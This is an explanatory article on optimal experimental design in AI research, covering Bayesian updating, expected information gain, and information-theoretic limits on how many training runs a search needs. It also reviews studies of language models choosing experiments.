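# Optimal experimental design and the limits on what better experiment choice can gain in AI research

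## Choosing experiments when runs are costly and results are noisy

Optimal experimental design is the branch of statistics that deals with which experiments to do, in what order and how many times, when each one uses resources and chance affects its result. It grew out of farm trials and factory inspection. It also applies to research on artificial intelligence (AI), where an experiment usually means training a model and measuring how well it performs. Each training, called a run, often takes a great deal of computing power, and researchers have far more ideas than runs to test them. The central question is how much more the best possible experimenter can learn or achieve than an ordinary one with the same fixed number of runs.

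How much better experiment choice can gain matters for forecasts of AI progress. Leading AI companies say they are building automated AI researchers (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). If such systems take over research while computing power stays fixed, further gains must come from better use of each run, though how much computing power limits progress is disputed. Other sciences already show a similar bottleneck in testing ideas. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Gamble (2026) describes a survey of 637 American and British researchers who reported saving about seven hours a week with AI. Nearly half also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

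In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) tried to directly measure research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and interpreting results, as distinct from carrying out the experiments. Sherburn compared 20 AI models with 24 human experts on eight open-ended research problems. The model under test proposed experiments and drew conclusions, while the same separate coding agent did the programming throughout. Each attempt ended after 40 hours of use of an H100, a data-centre chip, or 120 hours of elapsed time. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human attempts with less than half the computing power, a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so the real advantage could be slight or more than fourfold.

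The measured rate of progress also depends on the metric. Since December 2025 the multiplier of leading models has doubled about every 3.0 months, but their final scores have shown no such jump and double every 14.6 months. The two figures are compatible because, where extra runs add little to a score, a slightly better score is equivalent to a large saving in runs. Both figures compare models with people. Working out how far either group is from the best possible experimenter requires mathematics.

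### Beliefs, evidence and uncertainty

An experimenter begins with a set of possible answers, the hypothesis space, and gives each answer a probability. These starting probabilities are the prior. The probabilities after seeing a result are the posterior, and Bayes' rule leads from one to the other:

P(H | D) = P(H) × P(D | H) / P(D)

H is a hypothesis and D is the result of an experiment. P(D | H) is the probability of D if H is true, and P(D) is the average of that probability over all the hypotheses, weighted by their prior probabilities.

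A candidate is any change, setting or idea that an experiment could test. Suppose the candidate is a new way of filtering training data, and the researcher gives it a 10% chance of helping. If it helps, a test run beats the old recipe 80% of the time. If it does nothing, a test run still wins 20% of the time by luck. Before the run, the probability that the filter helps and the run wins is 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08, and the probability that the filter does nothing and the run wins is 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18. If the run wins, the posterior probability that the filter helps is therefore 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%. The filter is still probably useless, because it had only a 10% chance of helping to begin with.

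That posterior is the prior for the next run, which is why Loredo, in *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration*, considers the Bayesian approach well suited to step-by-step research. The table shows the same candidate over three wins in a row.

| Wins so far | Probability that the candidate helps | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.47 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.89 |
| 2 | 64% | 0.94 |
| 3 | 88% | 0.54 |

Entropy, in the last column, measures the uncertainty in a probability distribution. It is the sum of each probability times its base-2 logarithm, with the sign reversed: H = −Σ p log₂ p. Entropy is measured in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit. When hypotheses are equally likely, doubling their number adds one bit, so two hypotheses have 1 bit of entropy and 1,024 have 10.

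The first win in the table makes the researcher less certain, because the candidate had seemed almost surely useless and it is now an open question whether it is useful. Averaged over all possible results, however, an experiment can never raise entropy, and the average fall that the researcher predicts is the expected information gain.

The 20% of lucky wins comes from noise, which is variation in a result that the change under test didn't cause. One source in AI training is the seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the model's initial weights and the order of the data. Two runs that differ only in their seeds end with somewhat different scores. The table assumes a fresh seed for each run, since reusing a seed would largely repeat the same luck. Beyond seeds, an Anthropic researcher featured in Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* says that too many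 variables are always changing at once and that "running a controlled experiment is hard."

The prior often comes from earlier experiments. A University of Minnesota laboratory tested the potency of batches of one drug in 54 similar experiments, usually with sixty mice each. In *Bayesian Experimental Design*, Chaloner and Verdinelli use the spread of those 54 estimates as a prior for later batches. The noise probabilities need a similar basis. In the example, if luck produced wins 40% of the time instead of 20%, a single win would raise the candidate's probability to 18% instead of 31%. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, accept this dependence on assumptions as more or less unavoidable, since the experimenter is reasoning about data that do not yet exist. They think rules of thumb may work better when nobody can build an accurate model.

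### Learning, finding the best, deciding

The best experiment depends on the researcher's aim. Learning what is true, finding the best candidate, and making a good decision can require quite different runs.

A team's aim is learning when, for example, it wants to know how much two training recipes differ in average score. Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, worked out how to split a fixed number of observations to estimate such a difference. If the recipes' scores have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and the recipes receive n₁ and n₂ runs, the variance of the estimated difference is σ₁²/n₁ + σ₂²/n₂. For a fixed total number of runs, this variance is smallest when n₁/n₂ = σ₁/σ₂.

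Suppose a team has 100 runs to compare two recipes whose results have standard deviations of 3 and 1. An even split gives the estimated difference a variance of 9/50 + 1/50 = 0.20. Splitting the runs 75 to 25 reduces it to 9/75 + 1/25 = 0.16, which would take 125 runs with an even split. In general, with n runs and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the variance is 2(σ₁² + σ₂²)/n for an even split and (σ₁ + σ₂)²/n for the best split. The first is never more than twice the second, so the best allocation in this problem can help no more than doubling the number of runs would under an even split. Getting the full gain requires knowing the noise levels in advance; otherwise, some runs must be used to estimate them.

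An experiment meant to find out what is true can aim to estimate different quantities. Chaloner and Verdinelli discuss a study that took 18 blood samples from horses after a dose of a drug. An investigator might want to know the total exposure to the drug, when its concentration peaked, or how high the peak was, and sampling times that suit one aim may not suit the others.

A team that wants only the best candidate can ignore most of this. It doesn't need a precise score for a recipe that is plainly behind, and should spend its remaining runs on the close contenders. Robbins posed a related problem with two coins of unknown bias and a prize of $1 for every head. The player wants to toss the better coin as often as possible, not to estimate either coin's bias. Someone who picks a coin at random and sticks to it can lose up to 50 cents a toss on average compared with always using the better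 coin. Keeping the coin after heads and switching after tails is a crude rule, but it cuts the worst long-run loss to about 17 cents a toss. Problems like this, in which one spreads noisy trials over options of unknown quality, are now called bandit problems, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. Unlike the player, a research team usually cares much more about the candidate it ends up with than about how the trial runs scored.

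The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from seeing a result before making it. This depends on the consequences of the decision as well as the probabilities. Loredo remarks that a person may sensibly bet on an improbable outcome if the payoff is large and the possible loss small. Similarly, a team may include a doubtful change in an expensive training run if the change adds almost nothing to the cost and could help a lot. If the team would include the change whatever a test showed, the test has no value for that decision, even if it would yield many bits of information.

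### Where the ideas came from

Classical design began at Rothamsted, an agricultural research station in England, where Ronald Fisher arrived in 1919. In his essay *The arrangement of field experiments* (1926), he sought to make trials more precise and to get an honest estimate of the error that remained. Speed (1990), in *Introduction to "The Arrangement of Field Experiments"*, lists his methods as repeating each treatment, assigning treatments to plots at random, comparing treatments on similar ground, and varying several factors in one trial. Statisticians had mostly worked with fixed designs, which settle every experiment in advance, when Robbins argued in 1952 for adaptive designs, in which researchers choose each experiment after seeing earlier results. A memoir by the National Academy of Sciences (2024) traces multi-armed bandits to Robbins's paper. In 1956 Lindley used Claude Shannon's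 information theory to measure how much an experiment teaches when the aim is knowledge rather than a decision. Raiffa and Schlaifer addressed experiments meant to inform decisions in 1961, and Lindley combined the two approaches in 1972. Yet when Chaloner and Verdinelli reviewed the field, they knew of almost no real experiment that had been formally planned with Bayesian methods. Rainforth and colleagues attribute much of this to the difficulty of the computation, which has since fallen sharply.

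### Four ways to gain from skill

An experimenter with a fixed computing budget can get more out of it by choosing better experiments, reducing measurement noise, using less computing power per run, or learning more from each result. These gains multiply, so someone who needs half as many runs, and half as much computing power for each, gets four times as much from the same budget.

Choosing what to test includes coming up with good candidates, since ranking a list of ideas doesn't help if the best one is not on it. TasteVal fixes the research problem in advance. Owen and Bye gave AI agents a more demanding task, which was to find a new training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. That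 is far from 2.3 times an expert, though either weak ideas or weak execution could explain it.

Averaging over several seeds reduces random error only by the square root of the number of seeds, so halving the error takes four times as many runs. Careful comparison can reduce it with fewer runs. Fisher compared treatments on neighboring plots of similar ground. Similarly, researchers can train models with the old and new recipes on the same data in the same order, so that some of the random variation cancels out.

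Researchers usually make testing less expensive by using a proxy, a measurement such as a small training run that stands in for a more expensive one. Robbins mentions an early precursor, the small surveys that P. C. Mahalanobis used to plan a large census of jute acreage in Bengal. But a proxy introduces its own error, and repeating the proxy does not remove it. Speed makes much the same criticism of Fisher's field trials, which carefully controlled the variation between plots within one trial, although yields often varied far more between years and places. A team that trains twenty small models per candidate may know very precisely which candidate is best at small scale and still be wrong about which is best at large scale.

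There is a strict limit to how much a researcher can learn from a result. If the prior and the description of the noise are right, the posterior already contains everything the result can reveal about the hypotheses. Machines have been able to do this kind of updating for some time. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam, a laboratory robot that chose yeast experiments to separate competing hypotheses, ran them, and then updated the hypotheses' probabilities. A more skilled researcher can learn more from a run only by having a better prior, understanding the noise better, or recording more than the final score.

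Theory alone can bound some of these gains. Others depend on facts about AI training that researchers have to measure, such as how well small runs predict large ones. Loredo warns that optimal designs often bring only modest gains in the simple problems that statisticians can solve exactly.

### An example with 1,024 candidates

The limits are easy to compute in an artificial case. A team has 1,024 candidate changes to its training recipe, and exactly one of them helps while the rest do nothing. The team doesn't know which one helps, so each has a prior probability of 1/1,024 and the entropy is 10 bits. In one run, the team can switch on any set of changes, train a model and compare it with one trained on the old recipe. Without noise, the new model is better only if the set includes the helpful change. With noise, the comparison is sometimes wrong. The team can choose only which set to test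 next and how often to repeat a test.

In practice, some changes do harm, and a harmful change can hide a helpful one in the same run. Many changes also interact, so the effect of one depends on another. The statistician George Box told of engineers at SKF, a ball bearing maker, who planned eight production runs to compare two designs of cage, the part that holds the balls apart. Their colleague Christer Hellstrand showed them how to vary the heat treatment and the shape of the outer ring in the same eight runs. The cage design hardly mattered. On the scale they used, bearing life averaged 18 with neither of the other changes, 21 with the heat treatment alone, 23 with the new ring shape alone, and 106 with both.

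Engineers who tried one change at a time would have seen two minor improvements and missed a fivefold one. Allowing for interactions also makes the search larger. If the answer could be any pair of the 1,024 changes, there are 523,776 hypotheses instead of 1,024, and the entropy rises from 10 bits to about 19. We start with the simple case of one helpful change and no interactions, and relax it in later sections.

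## Scoring an experiment by the information it is expected to give

An experimenter can work out how much they are likely to learn from an experiment before running it. For each possible result, they compute the posterior and subtract its entropy from the entropy of the prior. The expected information gain (EIG) is the average of these differences, weighted by the predicted probability of each result.

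The data filter from the previous section has a 10% chance of helping, and a test run wins 80% of the time if the filter helps and 20% of the time if it doesn't. The entropy starts at 0.469 bits. A win has a probability of 26% and would raise the entropy to 0.890 bits, while a loss has a probability of 74% and would lower it to 0.179 bits. The expected entropy after the run is 0.26 × 0.890 + 0.74 × 0.179 = 0.364 bits, so the EIG is 0.469 − 0.364 = 0.105 bits.

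Starting from the result instead of the hypothesis gives the same number. A result that is a win 26% of the time has an entropy of 0.827 bits. Someone who already knew whether the filter helps would still be unsure of the result, because one comparison in five goes the wrong way. That remaining uncertainty is 0.722 bits, and the difference is 0.105 bits.

The two calculations agree because of Bayes' rule, which can be rearranged as P(H | D) / P(H) = P(D | H) / P(D). The EIG is the average of the base-2 logarithm of this ratio over all combinations of hypothesis and result:

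EIG = Σ P(H) × P(D | H) × log₂ [P(D | H) / P(D)]

The sum is the expected fall in uncertainty about the hypothesis when the left side of the rearranged rule is inside the logarithm, and the fall in uncertainty about the result that would come from knowing the hypothesis when the right side is. Information theorists call the sum the mutual information between hypothesis and result. It is zero only when every hypothesis gives the same probabilities for the results, which makes the experiment pointless. H can stand for whatever the experimenter wants to learn about, and Rainforth and colleagues mention the location of a function's highest point and the value of a future prediction. A team can therefore score its runs only by what they reveal about which recipe is best.

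### The score in the 1,024-candidate example

Without noise, anyone who knew which of the 1,024 changes helps could predict every run perfectly, so there is no leftover uncertainty to subtract and the EIG equals the entropy of the result. If the team switches on one candidate, the run wins with probability 1/1,024, and the EIG is 0.011 bits. A win would remove all 10 bits of uncertainty, but a loss, which is far more likely, only shortens the list from 1,024 candidates to 1,023. If the team switches on 512 candidates together, a win and a loss are equally likely, and either result halves the list. The EIG is then 1 bit, about 90 times as much as from testing one candidate.

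The table also gives the EIG when 20% of comparisons go the wrong way.

| Candidates switched on | Chance that the helpful one is among them | EIG without noise (bits) | EIG with 20% wrong comparisons (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.011 | 0.001 |
| 32 | 3.1% | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 256 | 25% | 0.81 | 0.21 |
| 512 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.28 |

Noise reduces every experiment's score, but it reduces the scores of poor experiments proportionally more. With noise, testing half the list is expected to give almost 240 times as much information as testing one candidate.

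### Why a result should be hard to predict

Noise makes the result of testing a single candidate quite hard to predict, giving it an entropy of 0.723 bits. But 0.722 of those bits come from the noise and would remain even if the team knew the answer, so the team would learn almost nothing from the run. In a good experiment, the result is hard to predict because the hypotheses imply different outcomes.

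Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *BED-LLM* with a game of 20 Questions in which the player already knows that the person to be guessed is a man born in the twentieth century. The question "Is this person European?" splits the remaining names nearly evenly, and the answer is clear for most names. The player's uncertainty about the answer is 0.97 bits, of which only 0.17 would remain if the player knew the name, so the question is worth 0.80 bits. Whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal is almost as uncertain, at 0.89 bits. But 0.88 bits would remain even if the player knew the name, because hardly anyone knows which Elvis Presley, for example, would have preferred, so this question is worth 0.01 bits.

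An experimenter can ignore the noise term if it is the same for every experiment, because subtracting a constant doesn't change the ranking. Tsilifis, Ghanem and Hajali (2015), in *Efficient Bayesian experimentation using an expected information gain lower bound*, make that assumption when they choose where to sample a polluted site. That assumption would be wrong for a team choosing between a benchmark with stable scores and one whose scores vary widely from seed to seed.

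Many AI experiments return a score instead of a win or a loss. There is an exact formula for the simplest case, in which the measured effect is the true effect plus noise and both follow normal distributions:

EIG = ½ × log₂(1 + S/N)

S is the variance of the true effect under the prior, and N is the variance of the noise. *Certified Bayesian optimal experimental design* (Doumbouya, Vidard and Zahm, 2026) gives the general version for many measurements at once. If a team thinks the effects of its changes vary about as much as the noise does, S equals N and one run is expected to give half a bit. Averaging four runs with different seeds cuts N to a quarter and raises the expected gain to 1.16 bits, little more than twice as much information from four times as many runs.

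### The procedure and its cost

In full, the method works as follows:

1. List the hypotheses and give each one a prior probability.
2. For each experiment on offer, draw a hypothesis at random according to those probabilities and simulate a result. Repeat this many times.
3. For each simulated result, calculate log₂ [P(D | H) / P(D)]. The average is the experiment's EIG.
4. Run the experiment with the highest EIG, or the highest EIG per unit of computing power if the costs differ.
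5. Update the probabilities with the real result and go back to step 2.

This loop looks only one experiment ahead; a later section covers planning further ahead. Rainforth and colleagues point out that the expected gains from successive experiments add up to the expected gain of the whole series, provided the experimenter updates everything uncertain in the model after each result, including quantities of no interest in themselves, such as the noise level.

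P(D), the overall probability of a simulated result, takes the most computation because it is itself an average over all the hypotheses. If the only possible results are win and loss, one can calculate it once for each. If the result is a number or a whole training curve, nearly every simulation produces a different result and needs its own average, so the calculation becomes an average of averages. With 1,000 simulated results and 1,000 hypotheses sampled for each, scoring one experiment takes a million evaluations. Rainforth and colleagues report that halving the typical error of such an estimate usually takes eight times as much computation, compared with four times for an ordinary average. The estimate is also biased, because the logarithm of an estimated average is off in a consistent direction.

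Calculating a bound on the EIG avoids the inner average. A variational bound replaces the exact posterior with an approximation q(H | D), often a neural network. The average of log₂ [q(H | D) / P(H)] never exceeds the EIG, and equals it when q is the exact posterior. An experimenter can therefore train the network to maximize the bound, then compare experiments by their bounds. Doumbouya and colleagues derive both a lower and an upper bound from variances and related matrices, without a nested average. Having both bounds lets an experimenter check how far the chosen experiment could be from the best one. These bounds are exact in the normal case above and get looser the further a problem departs from it.

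In 2021, Adam Foster and colleagues introduced another method, Deep Adaptive Design, which trains a neural network on simulated series of experiments to choose each design from all the earlier designs and results. Training takes a lot of computation, but afterwards each choice needs only one pass through the network. The network is specific to the hypotheses and noise in its simulations, so a team that changes either must retrain it.

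Errors in the score also distort the choice, because the experiment with the highest estimated EIG is often one whose EIG was overestimated. Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues measured this in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026), using a regression problem with ten design settings. Maximizing the noisy score led to experiments about 10% worse than the best available. Picking experiments at random, with higher probabilities for higher scores, reduced the shortfall to about 2.5%.

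In AI research, the computing time for these calculations is rarely the main obstacle. Guo (2026), in *MECHVAR*, scored 200 possible experiments against 100 hypotheses in 58 milliseconds on one processor thread, far less time than a training run takes. Supplying P(D | H) is much harder, because somebody has to say what each hypothesis predicts for a run that nobody has done.

### What the method gains over simpler choices

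*Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (King, Whelan and colleagues, 2004) gives an early measurement of the savings from choosing experiments well. The yeast robot Adam was used to work out which genes do what in the pathway that makes aromatic amino acids. It grew yeast strains that each lacked one gene and observed which strains could grow on which nutrients. Its strategy for choosing experiments did about as well as people, and cost a third as much as always choosing the cheapest experiment and a hundredth as much as choosing at random.

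Most of the hundredfold saving came from avoiding expensive experiments. By these numbers, cheapest-first choice cost about 33 times less than random choice, even though it ignores information. Considering more than price reduced the cost only by a further factor of three.

Guo applied the idea to machine learning. When a new method raises a benchmark score, the improvement usually has several possible explanations. A model that uses extra unlabeled data might be better because of the data, the way it distorts the training images, or a side effect on the optimization. Researchers investigate with ablations, which are runs that remove or alter one component. Guo starts with a list of explanations, a list of possible ablations, and a forecast of each ablation's result under each explanation, then asks which ablation to run next.

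Guo's own rule goes back to George Box and William Hill, who proposed in 1967 choosing experiments on which rival models make different predictions. Their score compares the predictions of every pair of models and gives more weight to pairs in which both models are probable. Guo proves that if the noise is the same everywhere, the Box–Hill score is the variance of the predictions divided by the variance of the noise. Suppose three explanations have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and predict scores of 0.15, 0.75 and 0.40 for some ablation. The weighted average is 0.38 and the variance is 0.0676. The difference between the predictions of the 50% and 30% explanations accounts for about 80% of that variance. MECHVAR picks the ablation with the largest variance. When the predictions differ little compared with the noise, this is also the ablation with the highest EIG.

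In simulated tests, each task had five explanations, ten ablations and a budget of four runs. In more than half the tasks, a wrong explanation initially looked better than it should have. Guo compared EIG and MECHVAR with random choice and with a "confirmation-first" rule, which picks the ablation that best separates the currently favored explanation from the others. The table shows how often each rule ended with the right explanation, over 1,250 tasks per row.

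| Condition | Random | Confirmation-first | EIG | MECHVAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts and noise level right | 95.92% | 99.68% | 100% | 100% |
| Forecasts moderately wrong | 75.28% | 91.12% | 94.08% | 94.32% |
| Forecasts badly wrong | 50.32% | 63.84% | 64.64% | 65.36% |
| Noise three times the assumed level | 73.84% | 92.08% | 94.24% | 94.72% |

When the model was right, choosing well hardly mattered, because almost any four of the ten ablations were enough to find the answer. It mattered much more when the forecasts were moderately wrong or the noise was three times the assumed level. In both cases, random choice ended with the wrong explanation more than four times as often as EIG. With badly wrong forecasts, EIG still beat random choice by 14 percentage points but failed more than a third of the time. The gap was wider on larger problems. With twelve explanations, 24 ablations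 and moderately wrong forecasts, EIG found the right explanation 93.3% of the time after four runs, compared with 52.3% for random choice.

Guo also ran a test with real model fits. The task was to classify small images of handwritten digits, to which Guo added two artificial shortcuts that a classifier could use instead of the digit itself. Six versions of the data differed in the strength of the digit signal and of each shortcut. The experimenter had to identify the version in use by choosing among seven interventions, such as removing or scrambling a shortcut. After one intervention, choosing by EIG identified the correct version 93% of the time, compared with 83% for random choice. After two, choosing by EIG was correct every time, while random choice was correct 95% of the time after two and 99.5% after four. Random choice therefore needed about twice as many runs to do as well as EIG,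 and somewhat more than that to reach near-certainty.

A rule that picked the intervention with the highest expected accuracy did worse than random choice, at 62% after one intervention, even though it used the same probabilities and forecasts as EIG. An intervention that leaves accuracy high often makes little difference under any explanation, so its result doesn't distinguish between the explanations. A team that always chooses the run most likely to score well can be slow to find out why its methods work.

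The advantage was much smaller when Guo replayed measurements from five machine-learning studies. On a scale where 1 means naming the right explanation from the start, choosing experiments by EIG scored 0.660 and choosing them at random scored 0.626. In all of these tests, the true explanation was on the list.

### Language models as experiment designers

Language models can supply hypotheses and forecasts for problems where nobody has written down a probability model, but they may not choose good experiments. *BoxingGym* (Gandhi, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on ten simulated scientific problems, including finding hidden signal sources and estimating how fast a disease spreads. Because each simulation is a known probability model, the researchers could calculate the EIG of every experiment a language model chose and compare it with the highest EIG among 100 random experiments.

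GPT-4o's experiments came closest to the best random experiment in expected information, but Qwen-32B chose relatively uninformative experiments even on some problems where it predicted well. Telling the models what the problem was about often made their predictions worse, in some cases because the models made a strong assumption early and stuck to it. Letting GPT-4o write and fit explicit statistical models did not reliably help either.

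Choudhury and colleagues used a calculation to choose which question a language model should ask. The model lists possible answers, discards any that contradict what it has already learned, and suggests questions. A program then uses the model's predicted replies to calculate each question's expected information gain (EIG) and asks the question with the highest EIG. Across six models and three versions of 20 Questions, this raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points over asking the model for a good question.

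The main difficulty was keeping track of the evidence. When the answers were animals, GPT-4o succeeded 45% of the time by itself and 93% with the full system. When it chose among the same suggested questions by its own judgment, it succeeded 70% of the time. When the system calculated the EIG without discarding answers that contradicted earlier replies, the scores were based on incoherent beliefs and success fell to 25%, well below GPT-4o by itself.

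These models are old, but newer work follows the same pattern. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) describes a shopping assistant that ranks questions proposed by a language model by their EIG. Its questions are more informative than those of a model that only reasons before asking. In *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026) train a model to ask informative questions by rewarding the reasoning that leads to them. The trained model does better at 20 Questions than earlier methods that calculate the EIG, and it uses much less computation. Some of the improvement carries over to questioning patients in a medical benchmark.

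*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) reports the test closest to real science, using 96,000 forecasting problems built from published experiments in cancer biology and genetics. A model sees a hypothesis and up to sixteen related results, and gives the probability that a direct test supported the hypothesis. Given one supported and one unsupported hypothesis, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would rate the supported one higher about three times in four. But their probabilities were so poorly scaled that, by average squared error, they did no better than always answering 50%. Models also tended to change their probabilities by more than the evidence justified.

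Igoe and colleagues then trained a much smaller open model, Qwen3-30B, to give accurate probabilities. Using it to pick experiments by EIG yielded about 2.5 times as much information per experiment as prompting the best frontier model did. This large gain came from better choice alone, but a team could not get it in a new field without data. The training set had 32,000 problems from each of three fields. When the researchers left one field out, the trained model still gave sensibly scaled probabilities in that field but lost much of its ability to tell which hypotheses were true.

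### When the list or the predictions are wrong

Bayes' rule can only move probability among the hypotheses on the list. Suppose a team assumes that one of the 1,024 changes helps, when in fact none does, and tests half of the remaining candidates in each run, without noise. Every run fails, and each time the team rules out the half it tested. After ten failures, one candidate is left with a probability of 100%, although the team has never switched it on. Testing that candidate would expose the mistake. But the team is already certain of the result, so the calculated EIG of that run is zero, and a team that relied on the score would never do it.

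Adding the hypothesis "none of these" solves the problem here because its predictions are clear. This is harder in research generally, where an explanation that nobody has thought of makes no definite predictions. *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) extends the list of hypotheses when it seems inadequate. The program chooses experiments on which its current models disagree, checks how well its best model predicts new results, and prompts a language model for new candidates if the error is too large. A similar check against a fresh run would catch the mistake in the 1,024-candidate example.

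Murphy's main test was to find the laws that govern the speed of simulated chemical reactions. The program started with three measurements and chose 22 more. In one case, it added laws to its list of candidates after experiments 6 and 15, and one from the second round cut the prediction error sharply. Across the benchmark, it needed far fewer experiments to reach a given accuracy than the alternatives, including a language model that chose its own experiments. But for one of the three reactions that the paper shows in detail, the program's best law after 15 experiments missed the accuracy target, which a rival program had met.

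Wrong predictions of the results are a more common problem than a missing hypothesis, because every noise estimate is somewhat off. Underestimating the noise makes a single win look too convincing, and the error compounds over several runs. If comparisons go wrong 40% of the time but the team believes the rate is 20%, then after three wins it will multiply the odds that a change helps by 64 instead of about 3.4. The mistake also affects the choice of experiments. The team uses the same probabilities to simulate both the results and the posteriors, so an experiment that teaches little can score as very informative.

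Abdulsamad and colleagues treat this as a game against an opponent who may change the true probabilities, within a set distance of the experimenter's model, so as to make the experiment as uninformative as possible. The experimenter picks the experiment with the best worst case. The solution replaces the EIG with a more cautious score and changes the update as well:

P(H | D) ∝ P(H) × P(D | H)^α

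The exponent α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 1 the update is ordinary Bayes' rule, and near 0 the experimenter learns almost nothing from any result. At α = ½, a win that would multiply the odds by 4 under Bayes' rule only doubles them.

They tried the method on an A/B test, which compares the success rates of two variants on 100 people, and made the real results vary more than the model assumed. With the ordinary method, the typical error in the estimated rates was 0.106 for the supposedly optimal split between the variants and 0.109 for a random split. With α = 0.115, the errors fell to 0.071 and 0.090. In a regression problem, caution reduced the error of the best design by only about 4%.

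The experimenter must choose α before seeing the data, and so has to guess how wrong the model might be. At the most cautious settings, with α of about 0.15 or less, the method assigned all 100 people to one variant. That reduced the average error over the two success rates, but the team would have learned nothing about the other variant.

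## The most that one run can reveal

Every run has a maximum expected information gain (EIG), which depends on how noisy its result is. A better choice of experiment can bring a team closer to that maximum but never past it. Over a series of runs, the maxima add up to a ceiling on what any experimenter can learn:

information learned ≤ the smaller of H and C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ

H is the entropy at the start, n is the number of runs, and Cᵢ is the most information that the result of run i can carry. The total information gained can't exceed H, because a team can't remove more uncertainty than it has. It also can't exceed the sum of the Cᵢ, because earlier results can improve the choice of the next run but can't make its result less noisy. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, derive the sum for both fixed and adaptive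 designs. Aldridge (2012), in *Adaptive Group Testing as Channel Coding with Feedback*, reached the same conclusion earlier for tests on pooled samples. The proof resembles the proof that a noisy telephone line carries no more information when the sender can check what arrived.

The ceiling applies to averages. A lucky win with a single candidate can exceed it, but this happens too rarely to lift the average above the ceiling.

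Adding the maxima also requires each run's noise to be independent of the noise in the others. Two models trained on the same data in the same order share some noise. Comparing them cancels the shared part, so the pair can reveal more than the sum of what each reveals alone. In the 1,024-candidate example, a run already includes such a comparison.

### What gets through the noise

Information theorists call Cᵢ a channel capacity. Claude Shannon introduced the idea to measure how much information a noisy communication line can carry. In an experiment, the true hypothesis corresponds to the message, and the result to the garbled version that arrives. If the result is a yes or no that is wrong with probability p, the capacity is:

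C = 1 − h(p), where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A yes/no result has at most 1 bit of entropy, and h(p) is the part that comes from noise alone. The last column of the table is 10 bits divided by the capacity, rounded up.

| Results that are wrong | Most bits per run | Fewest runs for 10 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 10 |
| 1% | 0.92 | 11 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 19 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 36 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 85 |
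| 40% | 0.03 | 345 |

Extra noise adds the most to the number of runs needed when results are already close to coin tosses. The capacity is then about 2.9 × (½ − p)², so halving a test's margin over chance quadruples the number of runs needed.

If the result is a score with normally distributed noise, the capacity is the ½ log₂(1 + S/N) of the previous section, where S is the variance of the true effects and N is the variance of the noise. That formula gave the EIG for normally distributed effects, and no other distribution of effects with the same variance gives more information. An S/N of 3 allows one bit per run, and an S/N of 15 allows two. Getting all 10 bits from a single score would require an S/N of more than a million, so the standard deviation of the noise would have to be about a thousandth that of the true effects.

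Reducing a score to a win or a loss wastes some of this capacity. Suppose the helpful change raises the score by 2.56 times the standard deviation of the noise, and the team declares a win if the score rises by more than half that amount. That verdict is wrong 10% of the time and carries at most 0.53 bits. If half the runs include the helpful change, S/N is 1.64, so the score itself could carry up to 0.70 bits. Keeping the score might therefore give up to a third more information per run.

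### From bits to a number of runs

The number of runs a team needs also depends on how often it can accept being wrong. Robert Fano's inequality connects the two. Let M be the number of hypotheses and e the probability that the team's final answer is wrong:

uncertainty left after the answer ≤ h(e) + e × log₂(M − 1)

Scarlett and Cevher explain the right-hand side by imagining someone who removes the remaining uncertainty in two steps. The first step is to tell the team whether its answer is right, which takes at most h(e) bits. If the answer is wrong, which happens with probability e, the second step is to name the correct hypothesis among the other M − 1, which takes at most log₂(M − 1) more bits.

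If the hypotheses start out equally likely, the initial uncertainty is log₂ M bits, and the runs have to supply the difference:

n × C ≥ log₂ M − h(e) − e × log₂(M − 1)

For 1,024 candidates and a 1% chance of a wrong final answer, the right-hand side is 10 − 0.08 − 0.10 = 9.82 bits. When 10% of results are wrong, each run provides at most 0.531 bits, so the team needs at least 19 runs (9.82 / 0.531 ≈ 18.5). Accepting a 10% chance of a wrong final answer reduces the minimum only to 17.

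A team can reduce the minimum number of runs further by settling for a shortlist. Scarlett and Cevher give a version of the inequality for approximate answers, which divides the number of hypotheses by the number that would be acceptable. Narrowing 1,024 candidates to 32 takes about 5 bits, instead of the 10 needed to identify a single one, so the minimum falls from 19 runs to 10.

Fano's inequality gives too loose a limit when a team has far fewer runs than it needs. With five noise-free runs and 1,024 candidates, it allows a success rate of up to 60%. But five yes/no results can come out in only 32 ways, so they can lead to only 32 different answers, and the success rate is at most 32/1,024, or about 3%. Even with nine runs, the team would succeed at most half the time. Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett (2019) call this limit the counting bound in *Group Testing*.

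### Finding one change among 1,024

Testing the 1,024 candidate changes one at a time, without noise, takes about 512 runs on average. Robert Dorfman described a faster method in 1943, when the US army was screening recruits for syphilis. The army could mix blood from many men, test the mixture, and retest the men individually only if the mixture was positive. The best version of this method for the 1,024 changes tests 32 pools of 32, then each member of the pool that tests positive, for at most 64 runs.

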